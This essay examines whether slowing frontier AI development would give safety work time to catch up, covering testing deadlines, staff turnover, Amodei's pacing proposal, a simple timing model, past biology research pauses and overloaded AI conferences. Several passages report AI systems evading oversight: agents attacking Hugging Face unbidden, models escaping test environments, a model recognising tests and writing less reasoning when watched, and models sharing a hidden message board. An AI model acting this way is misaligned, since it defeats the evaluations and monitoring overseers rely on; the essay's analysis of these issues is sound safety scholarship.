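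*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) suggests that time pressure causes more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones, and that experienced workers suffer less from it. If so, haste would probably be particularly harmful in testing a new frontier model, which is complex work that few people have done for long. However, the paper presents both ideas as hypotheses to test, and some of its evidence comes from outside software.

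Some direct evidence also comes from AI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Both articles and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another.

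OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation is reasonable, because software can run in hours some tests that would take people weeks, but it doesn't answer a more specific complaint in the Financial Times report. OpenAI had committed to customised tests of whether people could misuse its models, for instance to develop biological weapons. These tests require specialised data, extra training of the model and outside experts. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had carried them out only on older, less capable models.

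Some testers had also examined "checkpoints", versions of a model that OpenAI went on to develop further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, because the public would use a different version from the one tested. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

The sources blamed the short testing times on competition, not exhaustion. A fully rested team would have faced the same deadline and had to leave out much the same work. The episode therefore supports the claim that a fast pace harms safety, but offers little evidence that it does so by tiring people out. These accounts also don't link the shorter tests to any particular fault that reached the public.

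The 2025 figures may no longer describe OpenAI. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explains that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that the new requirements slow its releases. The paper does not state how many days testers now get. Anthropic later announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve safety, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

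### When experienced people leave

Long hours and time pressure probably also make people more likely to quit. A survey of American arms manufacturers in the Second World War, which Pencavel cites, found more absences, accidents and staff turnover where people worked 60 hours a week or more. The 2017 review also links time pressure to higher turnover, again as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

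An experienced tester knows many things that rarely appear in a report. They may remember which alarming results usually turned out to be bugs in the test, or why the team abandoned a method two years ago. If they leave, their replacement may dismiss a real warning as a bug or spend weeks on a method the team already knew didn't work.

The Boston hospital is a rough comparison. Interns there lost important details between the day and night shifts, even though they worked in the same building and had an hour to talk. A researcher who resigns may never brief their successor, and may go on to work for a competitor.

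Experience matters less in some jobs. In one munitions operation, the wartime investigators found no appreciable difference in output between experienced workers and newcomers. That task was repetitive, though, and testing a model that behaves in new ways is probably much harder to learn. No study appears to have measured how the quality of an AI lab's safety work changes after an experienced person leaves.

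When a researcher leaves an employer, the field may still keep their knowledge. The research director who left AISI, for example, planned to start another safety organisation and could use the same knowledge there. Companies can also reduce the damage at little expense by having people write down what they know and by giving two people responsibility for each important test. But both measures take time, and a rushed team can easily put them off.

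### Fatigue in incident reviews

Accident investigations should be a good place to find out whether exhaustion has already contributed to an AI accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the attack has sections on security, the agents' behaviour, monitoring and incident response, but none of its headings mentions staffing or fatigue. No published review of any other AI incident appears to name either as a cause.

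Some details are consistent with an overstretched staff. An internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Four people familiar with its procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up (The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*).

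But even a well-rested team could fall behind if machines produced records faster than anyone could read them. The delay may equally have come from unclear responsibility, or from staff being used to such incidents, since one employee told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before. OpenAI responded partly by adding AI systems to monitor the agents, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*. This might help with the volume of data even if staff worked the same hours.

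If a review doesn't mention fatigue, that is only weak evidence that fatigue played no part. A company investigating itself has little reason to disclose that its staff were exhausted, and an investigator who never asks about working hours will not find out. To test whether fatigue contributed, a review would have to record how long the people on duty had been working, how much they had slept and how many warnings each had to read.

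## What would the field do with more time?

The field would probably use extra time to make its tests harder to fool, watch its models more closely and let more outsiders check the results. Much of this work needs only today's models, so a slowdown could help with it straight away. Other work may need models that nobody has built yet, and a slowdown would delay it. Someone can therefore accept premise 1, that safety lags behind capability, and still doubt premise 2, that time would let it catch up.

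### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier AI company Anthropic, made the most prominent recent version of the maturity argument in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

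Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that he believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for this, so it is best read as an informed guess.

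He thought calls to slow down had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. Studying the risks of misaligned AI on them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment.

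The 2023 letter's signatories had few clear proposals for what should follow a pause, but the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four things Amodei would spend the time on: "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing. Operational excellence needs care and staff time more than new science. It means running training and tests competently, for example by making sure that a model in a hacking test cannot reach the open internet.

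Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gave a more specific list after signing an open letter that summer on preparing to pace AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the list in full. Thomas wants much better interpretability, stronger mechanisms for controlling models, a well-funded group of independent auditors with plenty of practice, and detailed investigations of individual incidents, some of them by outsiders. He also wants better defences against biological threats, which people could work on without access to any AI model.

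Amodei has a commercial interest in how a slowdown works. His company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he argues that leading developers would not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. But Jakub Pachocki, a senior figure at his main rival, OpenAI, has reached a similar view. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

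### What is immature?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the broadest account of the field's condition. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't endorse a slowdown. It was finished in February, before the incidents that alarmed Amodei.

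They found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. A developer might therefore miss a dangerous ability. This matters for the maturity argument because the field's methods can get worse as well as better, since a test that worked last year may not work on this year's model.

OpenAI's Astra model seems to be an example. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez says safety testers found that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, but Astra wrote much less of it when they told it that someone was reading. Rodriguez adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Her account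 is second-hand and meant for a podcast audience, and she does not say how the testers measured either effect.

If she is right, the two problems are worse together. Bengio and colleagues recommend thinking of safeguards as layers, so that when one fails another can still prevent harm. Layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. But both layers fail for the same reason if a model behaves well because it detects a test and writes less because it detects that somebody is reading.

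Other methods have more ordinary weaknesses. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, stop being useful once most models score near the top. The results of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues cite research that questions whether red-teaming can produce reliable, repeatable results. So it is not yet clear that two teams testing the same model would reach the same verdict, which is one of the simplest checks of a field's maturity.

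Monitoring looks weaker still. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that the company found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. Noticing that the board existed should not have needed any scientific advance, even though reading every message would have been impossible. This part of the gap is an operational failure that a company could start to repair within weeks.

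Judging whether a model is safe enough will take much longer. Engineers in some older industries write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. Researchers have begun to explore what a safety case for frontier AI might look like, and some companies mention the idea in their safety policies. But according to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

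The surrounding institutions are also young. Several platforms collect reports of AI incidents, and auditing is a growing field, but companies still do most risk management voluntarily. Twelve of them published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025. Outside testers often have limited access, and few organisations have the reputation to do the work. The outline of an episode of ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* refers to "METR's monopoly on trust". METR, a small nonprofit, cannot examine every model from every company.

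Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is perhaps the best general argument for slowing. If development were slower, researchers would have longer to gather evidence about each generation of models before the next one made that evidence out of date, so waiting would be less dangerous.

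### What can hiring speed up?

Companies could keep their pace if more money and safety staff could fix all of this quickly. Some of the work can easily be divided among more people. Ten people can attack a model in ten different subjects at once, or guard ten systems, and twenty can do roughly twice as much.

Other work has to happen in order. A team designs a test, runs it, discovers that the model recognised it, works out why, and designs a better one. The team may then need a new model to find out whether the improved test still works, and a bigger team would not make that model arrive sooner. The table gives a rough judgement for each part of the field.

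| Part of the field | What maturing it takes | How far hiring helps |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Tests that models don't recognise and that different teams can repeat | Partly: more people can write tests, but each redesign depends on the last result |
| Security | Properly isolated test environments, well-guarded model files, rehearsed responses to break-ins | A great deal |
| Monitoring | Tools that find the few dangerous records among millions, and staff with the authority to act | A great deal at first, less once only new methods would help |
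| Incident reporting | Shared definitions, a trusted body to collect reports, enough cases to show patterns | Little: the cases build up over time |
| Safety cases | Reliable tests, and worked examples that critics have tried to break | Little until the tests improve |
| Independent auditors | Access, money and a record of catching real faults | Partly: the record takes repeated audits |
| Trained people | Experience with several generations of models | Little at first: newcomers need time and somebody to teach them |

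Suppose a safety programme would take 24 months, with 16 months for steps that must be done in order and eight for work that extra staff could share. Doubling the staff would cut the shared part to four months and the whole programme to 20. Even unlimited hiring could not bring it below 16. In practice the gain would be smaller, because experienced staff would have less time for their own work while training newcomers.

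So hiring more people can partly substitute for slowing down. A company that says it needs more time should first explain why more people couldn't do the work, and that would be hard to explain for security and routine monitoring. The case for more time is much stronger where the field is waiting for results, trust or experience.

### How much would a slowdown help?

A simple model shows when slower progress closes the gap. Suppose safety work needs *S* months and a dangerous capability is *C* months away. If *S* is larger than *C*, the capability arrives *S* − *C* months before the safeguards are ready.

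Now developers slow progress by a factor *f*, so that each step takes *f* times as long. The capability arrives after *fC* months, which gives everyone (*f* − 1)*C* extra months. But a share *p* of the safety work has to wait for newer models, and those also come more slowly. That share now takes *f* times as long, which adds (*f* − 1)*pS* months. The shortfall therefore changes by

(*f* − 1)(*pS* − *C*).

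The slowdown helps when this number is negative, which happens when the work that waits for newer models, *pS*, is less than *C* months.

If *S* = 24 and *C* = 12, the shortfall is 12 months at the present pace. *C* is the upper end of Amodei's guess about a dangerous swarm, and *S* is invented. The results below assume that progress slows by a factor of 1.5.

| Share of safety work that waits for newer models | Capability arrives | Safety work is ready | Shortfall |
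|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| A quarter | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |
| Half | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Three quarters | Month 18 | Month 33 | 15 months |

If a quarter of the work waits, the slowdown cuts the shortfall by three months. If half waits, the slowdown leaves the shortfall unchanged, and if three quarters waits, it increases the shortfall. To eliminate the shortfall, developers would have to slow to half their speed if none of the work waited, and to a third if a quarter did. If half the work waited, no steady slowdown would be enough.

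Amodei's remark about bacteria is in effect a claim about *p*. In 2023 almost all useful safety work had to wait for better models, so a pause would have gained little. He thinks most of it can now be done with the models companies already have. But nobody has measured *p*, and it probably differs between kinds of work. It should be close to zero for guarding model files and much higher for learning how more capable models deceive their testers.

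The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that people do nothing else while they wait for a newer model. If they could switch freely to other safety tasks, the shortfall in the half-and-half case would drop from 12 months to six. For real teams, it would be somewhere in between, since an interpretability researcher cannot easily become a security engineer for a few months.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. Suppose again that half of the safety work waits for newer models. Developers could go at full speed for nearly 12 months while safety staff did that half, then stop just short of the dangerous capability for another 12 months while staff did the rest on models they already had. This would eliminate the shortfall, and it resembles the cycle of small steps and stops that Planned Obsolescence proposed in 2023. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that human delays used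 to create gaps between models, in which researchers could probe new abilities and design better tests. He would now create such gaps deliberately.

It is hard to know when to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei as wanting to slow to about 50, but corrected this to 85 after Amodei's follow-up essay in November. Häggström himself would stop the car. If nobody knows *C*, a developer can't plan to stop just before it, so stopping early is safer. But a company might then stop years before it needed to, and it would have to decide without new evidence when to start again.

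The factor *f* also needs care. Dean Ball, another signatory of the summer letter, told critics that the slowdown he wanted was temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it was at the time. He expected AI-run research to speed everything up, and he wanted a smaller speedup. A slowdown of that kind could be worth having, but it would not return researchers to last year's pace.

### Reasons to doubt that time would help

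The oldest objection is that a slowdown creates an overhang, because chip makers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods while developers hold back. If the computing power available for one training run doubles every year, the first run after a complete two-year stop could use four times as much as the last run before it. Developers would skip the models in between, on which testers could have learned to recognise new dangers. A misaligned system that tried to copy itself would also have more computing power available to it.

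A slower pace reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If companies spent the same two years increasing the size of their runs at half the usual rate, the largest run would double while the available computing power quadrupled. A sudden return to full speed could then still bring a twofold jump. Developers could avoid the jump by raising the limit in steps. They might also order fewer chips if they expected to use fewer, since they buy data centres hoping to earn revenue from better models. But they could also use the idle chips to run many copies of an AI that does research, which would find better methods to use once the limit ended.

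A second doubt is whether today's models can teach researchers enough about tomorrow's. In five years, people may apply Amodei's bacteria comparison to experiments on the models of 2026. Astra's behaviour supports both sides. Testers can now study how a model responds when it recognises a test, but they had no such model a few years ago, so more time in 2023 would not have prepared them well for the problem. If each generation of models behaves in ways researchers did not expect, some safety work will always have to wait until the models exist.

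Delay also postpones benefits, and Amodei takes this more seriously than most people who want to slow down. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a two-year delay could be fatal for patients in the same position.

The size of this loss depends largely on what slows down. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models while people go on using the current ones. She thinks today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. That reduces the loss, though it can't help anyone whose treatment depends on a more capable model.

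To estimate roughly how much safer a one-year delay would have to make AI, suppose that advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years and that a disaster would destroy all of them. The delay would lose about a fiftieth of the benefits, so it would break even if it lowered the chance of disaster by about two percentage points. If that chance is 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, the year would have to remove about a fifth of the danger. A delay that would "greatly reduce the risk", in Amodei's words, would easily be worthwhile, but one that companies wasted would not. On these numbers, someone who thinks the chance of disaster is below 2% should reject the delay however well companies used the time.

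### Could AI do the safety work?

AI companies plan to use AI to speed up safety research. If this works, calendar time matters less, because thousands of AI systems could do in a month what a human team does in years. Some supporters of slowing development are hopeful about this too. Thomas would use a slowdown partly to put "tons of effort" into automating alignment research.

But the same systems also speed up capability work. In the earlier example, safety work takes 24 months and the dangerous capability is 12 months away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the safety work takes 12 months and the capability arrives in six. The shortfall drops from 12 months to six, but models improve as much in those six months as they would have in 12, so the gap in ability between the models and the safeguards is just as wide.

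Automation narrows that gap only if it helps safety more than capability, and there are reasons to expect the reverse. A capability researcher can often tell from a score whether a new method works, and AI improves fastest where it can check its own results like this. A safety researcher has to work out whether a model would behave well in situations no test has covered. AI can write the code and run the experiments, but a person still has to judge whether the conclusion is right, and that judgement doesn't get faster as AI does. If AI doubled the speed of capability work but made safety work only 50% faster, the safety work would take 16 months and the danger would arrive in six.

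Trust is also a problem, because a model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched is a poor choice for judging whether its successor is safe. Developers could still give it narrow tasks whose answers people can check, which would probably save a lot of time on testing and monitoring. This approach would help much less with the judgements in a safety case.

A company with AI systems that do research could favor safety over capability work by choosing which projects they work on. It might, for example, reserve its best model for safety projects for some months before using it to improve other models. Automating research would then be a reason to slow capability work, because the delay would give safety projects a head start. Extra months would also be most useful in this situation, since an AI research team gets more done in each one.

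### One extra year or many?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Amodei's extra year or two is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the group that making the risk very small would require "many years of slowdown". He doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AIs help with the research. He calls the companies' plans for that help nebulous.

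Amodei and Lifland set different standards. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk before models reach critical levels of capability. Lifland wants high confidence about systems far more capable than people. Both could be right, because two years might be enough to stop agents from escaping a test environment but not enough to tell whether a superintelligence would be safe.

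They do disagree about what should happen next. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The timing model helps explain why someone who expects the work to take many years would prefer a pause. If safety work needs ten years and the danger is one year away, a steady slowdown stops helping once a tenth of the work has to wait for newer models. With a two-year programme, that point came when half of the work had to wait. Small slowdowns also do very little to close a nine-year gap. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that keeping each new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by only about two months.

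Neither side has shown how long the work will take. Amodei gives no calculation for his year or two, and Lifland's "many years" is a judgement about how hard alignment is. No one has aligned a superintelligence, so neither can base an estimate on similar projects, as an engineer can when building a bridge. Lifland himself believes that, given the current state of risk assessment, governments would have to make contested judgements when deciding whether to block a model.

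*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also by Mowshowitz, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doubts that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. That distinction seems reasonable. There is good evidence that one or two extra years would help with security, monitoring and basic testing, where people can already describe the faults and how to fix them. The evidence is much weaker for superintelligence, where the faults may not yet exist in any model researchers could study.

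### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice held back research for safety, with quite different results. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria might carry drug resistance or genes from tumour viruses out of the laboratory.

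The request covered two kinds of experiment and did not affect most of biology. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the general postponement with precautions that required more containment for experiments that seemed riskier. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed rules for the researchers it funded.

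Biologists also developed a new safety tool during the two years. Scientists at Asilomar had proposed working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama bred such a strain, although it took much longer than people at the meeting had expected. The group could do this without running the experiments that everyone feared, so *p* in the timing model was small for this part of the work.

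The pause in recombinant DNA research gave scientists time to build containment, but they had to do an experiment to find out how dangerous the work was. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, inside a laboratory with the strictest containment. The results suggested that the risk was much lower than many had feared, and by the early 1980s the NIH had relaxed most of its rules.

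The restrictions did limited harm to researchers, some of whom lost a year or two on particular projects. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the national rules and stopped the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months from July 1976. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its work on human insulin to a high-containment laboratory in England. A rival team working with Genentech made human insulin first, using synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover. James Watson came to regret signing Berg's letter.

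The second pause lasted longer and produced less that laboratories could use. It began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or help them spread more easily among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily.

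Officials and advisers spent the next three years working on how to decide which experiments to fund. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk and benefit analysis of about 1,000 pages, but found little good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review panel for the riskiest proposals. The panel examined only a handful of projects in the following years, and critics complained that it worked in secret. Scientists still disagreed about which experiments were too dangerous.

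Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. Five of those ten concerned MERS, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. A postdoctoral researcher's contract on one of the other 11 could easily have ended before funding resumed. The pause put a few dozen people's projects on hold while others discussed the rules, and it did not fund those researchers to make the experiments safer.

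Both pauses were easier to arrange than a slowdown in AI would be. Berg's field was small and mostly academic, and companies had only begun to enter it when the NIH published its rules. The gain-of-function pause affected a few laboratories that depended on one government for money. But the difference in results had more to do with how people used the time. The recombinant DNA scientists had a short list of experiments, a date for a meeting and a technical problem to work on while they waited. An AI company could do the same by naming the runs it will postpone, the tests it will build before it resumes them, and the outsiders who will try to break those tests.

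## Would a slower publishing pace make research better?

A slower publishing pace would probably make AI papers more careful, but it would hardly slow the companies that build frontier models. University researchers rarely have a product to launch. Their pace depends on conference deadlines, volunteer reviewers, and employers who count publications when hiring.

In most sciences, researchers publish in journals, which take submissions all year. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, each of which usually has one submission deadline a year. The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Volunteer reviewers score each paper, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends whether to accept it.

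### From deadlines to overloaded reviewers

The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* that his group had a deadline roughly every two months. Students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in time. He thought a typical PhD produced at least 50% more papers than 20 or 30 years earlier.

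Students have good reason to publish quickly. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020), a summary of discussions at a NeurIPS workshop, explains that top universities and companies hire people with first-author papers at the main conferences. Doctoral programmes often expect applicants to have published already.

The resulting numbers are very large. The table gives official counts from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026).

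| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) puts the number for 2026 at around 40,000. This is not an official count, but if it is right, submissions nearly doubled from 2025 to 2026.

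Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the supply of good reviewers has grown much more slowly. NeurIPS found 20,518 reviewers in 2025, but it had to appoint more self-nominated area chairs who had never done the job there. Mao (2026) writes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that he handled 16 papers, more than he had at any earlier conference, and took the time from his daily work and weekends. The problem already existed in 2020, when VentureBeat's *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* quoted an industry researcher with so many conference duties that reading and coding felt like a spare-time activity.

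Tired reviewers judge papers less reliably. The NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised a paper's score just to end an argument with its authors, then criticised the paper or stayed silent in private discussion with the area chair.

Unreliable verdicts in turn create more work, because researchers can reasonably resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference and hope for better luck. In 2014 NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers. The results suggested that a second committee would reject most of the papers the first had accepted, though the estimated share ranged from 40% to 75%.

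Suppose every submission has a 25% chance of acceptance and authors resubmit rejected papers up to twice. About 58% of papers eventually get in, and the average paper goes through review 2.3 times. More than half of all reviewing then goes to papers that somebody has already reviewed. Good papers actually have better odds than bad ones, but the example shows how rejection can add to the reviewing load.

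AI tools have made this worse. Raffel gave a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) a few papers and a generic outline of the research process, and found it could produce a plausible submission in a few hours. ICLR's chairs found that many 2026 submissions cited nonexistent papers. They rejected every paper with a confirmed case, after at least three people had checked each one their software flagged. In June 2026 NeurIPS (2026) announced it would reject 178 position papers (papers that argue for a view), or 18.4% of those submitted, because detection software indicated that AI had written too much of them.

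### What happens to the quality of the papers?

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes papers that present guesses as explanations, add mathematics to impress reviewers, or credit a new design for gains that came from something else. For example, a series of published improvements in language modelling turned out to come from better tuning of the models' settings. With equally careful tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 beat the newer ones.

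They suspect that rapid growth is partly responsible. Newer reviewers may miss subtle errors, while experienced but overworked ones may rely on a checklist and reward formulaic papers. But they call this speculation and admit that machine learning has raised its standards in some ways, such as making results easier to reproduce.

The pressure to publish also affects which questions people study. In *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research*, Kann, Dudy and McCarthy (2022) argue that it leads researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, to avoid ambitious projects that might fail. They also argue that some researchers split one substantial paper into several thin ones, which take reviewers longer to read. The most prolific first author they found had published 16 papers in 2021. If each took a week to write, that person spent nearly a third of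 the year writing.

These arguments are reasonable and come from people who know the field well, but nobody appears to have tested them by comparing the papers that similar researchers write with and without deadlines.

### Papers per professor

In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) divided the number of AI publications from 2015 to 2024 in CSRankings, a public database of computer-science departments, by the number of "effective" faculty members. A professor who works in three areas counts as a third of a person in each. By this measure, output per effective faculty member roughly doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year, over twice the rate in other parts of computer science. If the trend continues, it will pass six by 2030.

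Chen and colleagues call this a "per-author" rate in their summary, but it is a rate per professor. Students do much of the hands-on work on many papers, but the rate doesn't count them. A professor with 12 students would look more productive than one with four, even if all the students wrote papers at the same pace. The figure is good evidence that AI departments publish far more than they used to, but weaker evidence that each researcher is working harder.

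Their evidence on wellbeing is weaker still. They collected 405 threads about conferences, posted between 2022 and 2025 on a machine-learning forum on Reddit. Software that scores the emotional tone of words classed 71% of the threads as negative, and 34.6% of those negative threads contained words such as "anxiety", "burnout" or "stress". In the paper's summary, they report this as 35% of all the discussion, but the correct figure is about a quarter.

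People are more likely to post about a conference when it has just rejected them, and scoring software can mistake technical terms such as "loss" and "error" for negative emotion. The study also doesn't compare its results with forums for other subjects. It shows that many people complain about AI conferences and that a good number of them mention distress, but like the interviews with staff at AI companies, it can't show how common burnout is.

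### What have conferences tried?

Bengio proposed a journal-first model in 2019, inspired by the "slow science" movement, which values time to think and check. Researchers would put a draft online at once and send it to a journal with a fast review process. Conferences would then choose talks from the papers the journal had accepted, including some a year or two old. With no fixed deadline, authors would have a reason to keep improving a paper before submitting it. Reviewers could spread their work over the year, and a paper could go back for revision instead of starting again with new reviewers.

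The field has partly adopted a slower pace. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022, takes submissions on a rolling basis and by default assigns each reviewer at most six papers a year. It also stops taking new submissions for about a month over the winter holidays, according to its news page (TMLR, 2026). TMLR published more than 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 the year before (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024, *2024 TMLR Annual Report*).

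In October 2025 TMLR joined a scheme that lets researchers present their journal papers at the three main conferences. The track at NeurIPS (2026) has 88 such papers, including 64 from TMLR. The 88 papers equal less than 2% of the number NeurIPS accepted through its main track in 2025. So journal-first publishing works, and some researchers like it, but it has grown without replacing the conferences. Journals also need reviewers, and TMLR had slightly fewer in 2024 than in 2023, although it published about two thirds more papers. In 2026 it introduced yearly limits on submissions per author.

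Other venues have limited submissions too. AAAI, another large AI conference, capped them at 15 per author for its 2021 meeting. ICLR allows 20 per author for its 2027 meeting, and only one of them can be a paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. If an author exceeds either limit, the organisers will reject the surplus at random.

These limits are too loose to cut the load by much. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026, and the organisers find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to that many. About 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people with more than one such paper. The second rule would therefore have affected at most about 8% of submissions. It may do more in 2027, because the organisers expect many more papers without a qualified reviewer.

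The second rule also has drawbacks. New researchers with several good papers will have to choose between them, and an experienced researcher can now offer to put their name on a paper they did not work on. Chen and colleagues object to caps because caps leave the pressure to publish in place and hurt junior researchers most. But a much lower cap, perhaps three papers, would at least give senior researchers a reason to submit their best work. No major conference appears to have tried a cap that strict. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, an NLP journal, instead temporarily blocks authors from resubmitting papers that scored badly, which directly reduces repeat reviewing.

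Some conferences penalise careless reviewers. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because one of the authors had been a grossly negligent reviewer. ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) told NLP researchers that all authors must register to review or lose their submission. This increases the number of reviews, but it can't make up for a reviewer's inexperience.

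Publishing negative results would also help, because other researchers would learn which ideas had failed before spending months on them. The 2019 workshop invited authors to write "retrospectives" about flaws they had since found in their own papers. A 2020 NeurIPS workshop where Bengio spoke tried pre-registration, in which reviewers judge a plan before anyone knows the result, so authors have no reason to hide a failure. Both seem to have remained experiments. Participants in 2019 worried that admitting mistakes could damage a junior researcher's career, and suggested that senior researchers go first.

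Staged release is meant to improve safety more than quality. Researchers first examine how people could misuse a result, then publish it in steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing a small version in February and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists had already published their own copy in August, so the delay gained only a few months. Conferences can't easily stage releases. NeurIPS recruits ethics reviewers, but researchers may already have put a paper online by the time those reviewers see it.

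### The case for fast, untidy research

Lipton and Steinhardt list several objections to their own advice, including one from some early readers who compared research to stochastic gradient descent. This method trains a model by adjusting it after each small sample of data instead of after all of it. Each adjustment is less accurate, but the model usually learns faster because it is adjusted much more often. A field might likewise learn more from many rough papers than from a few polished ones.

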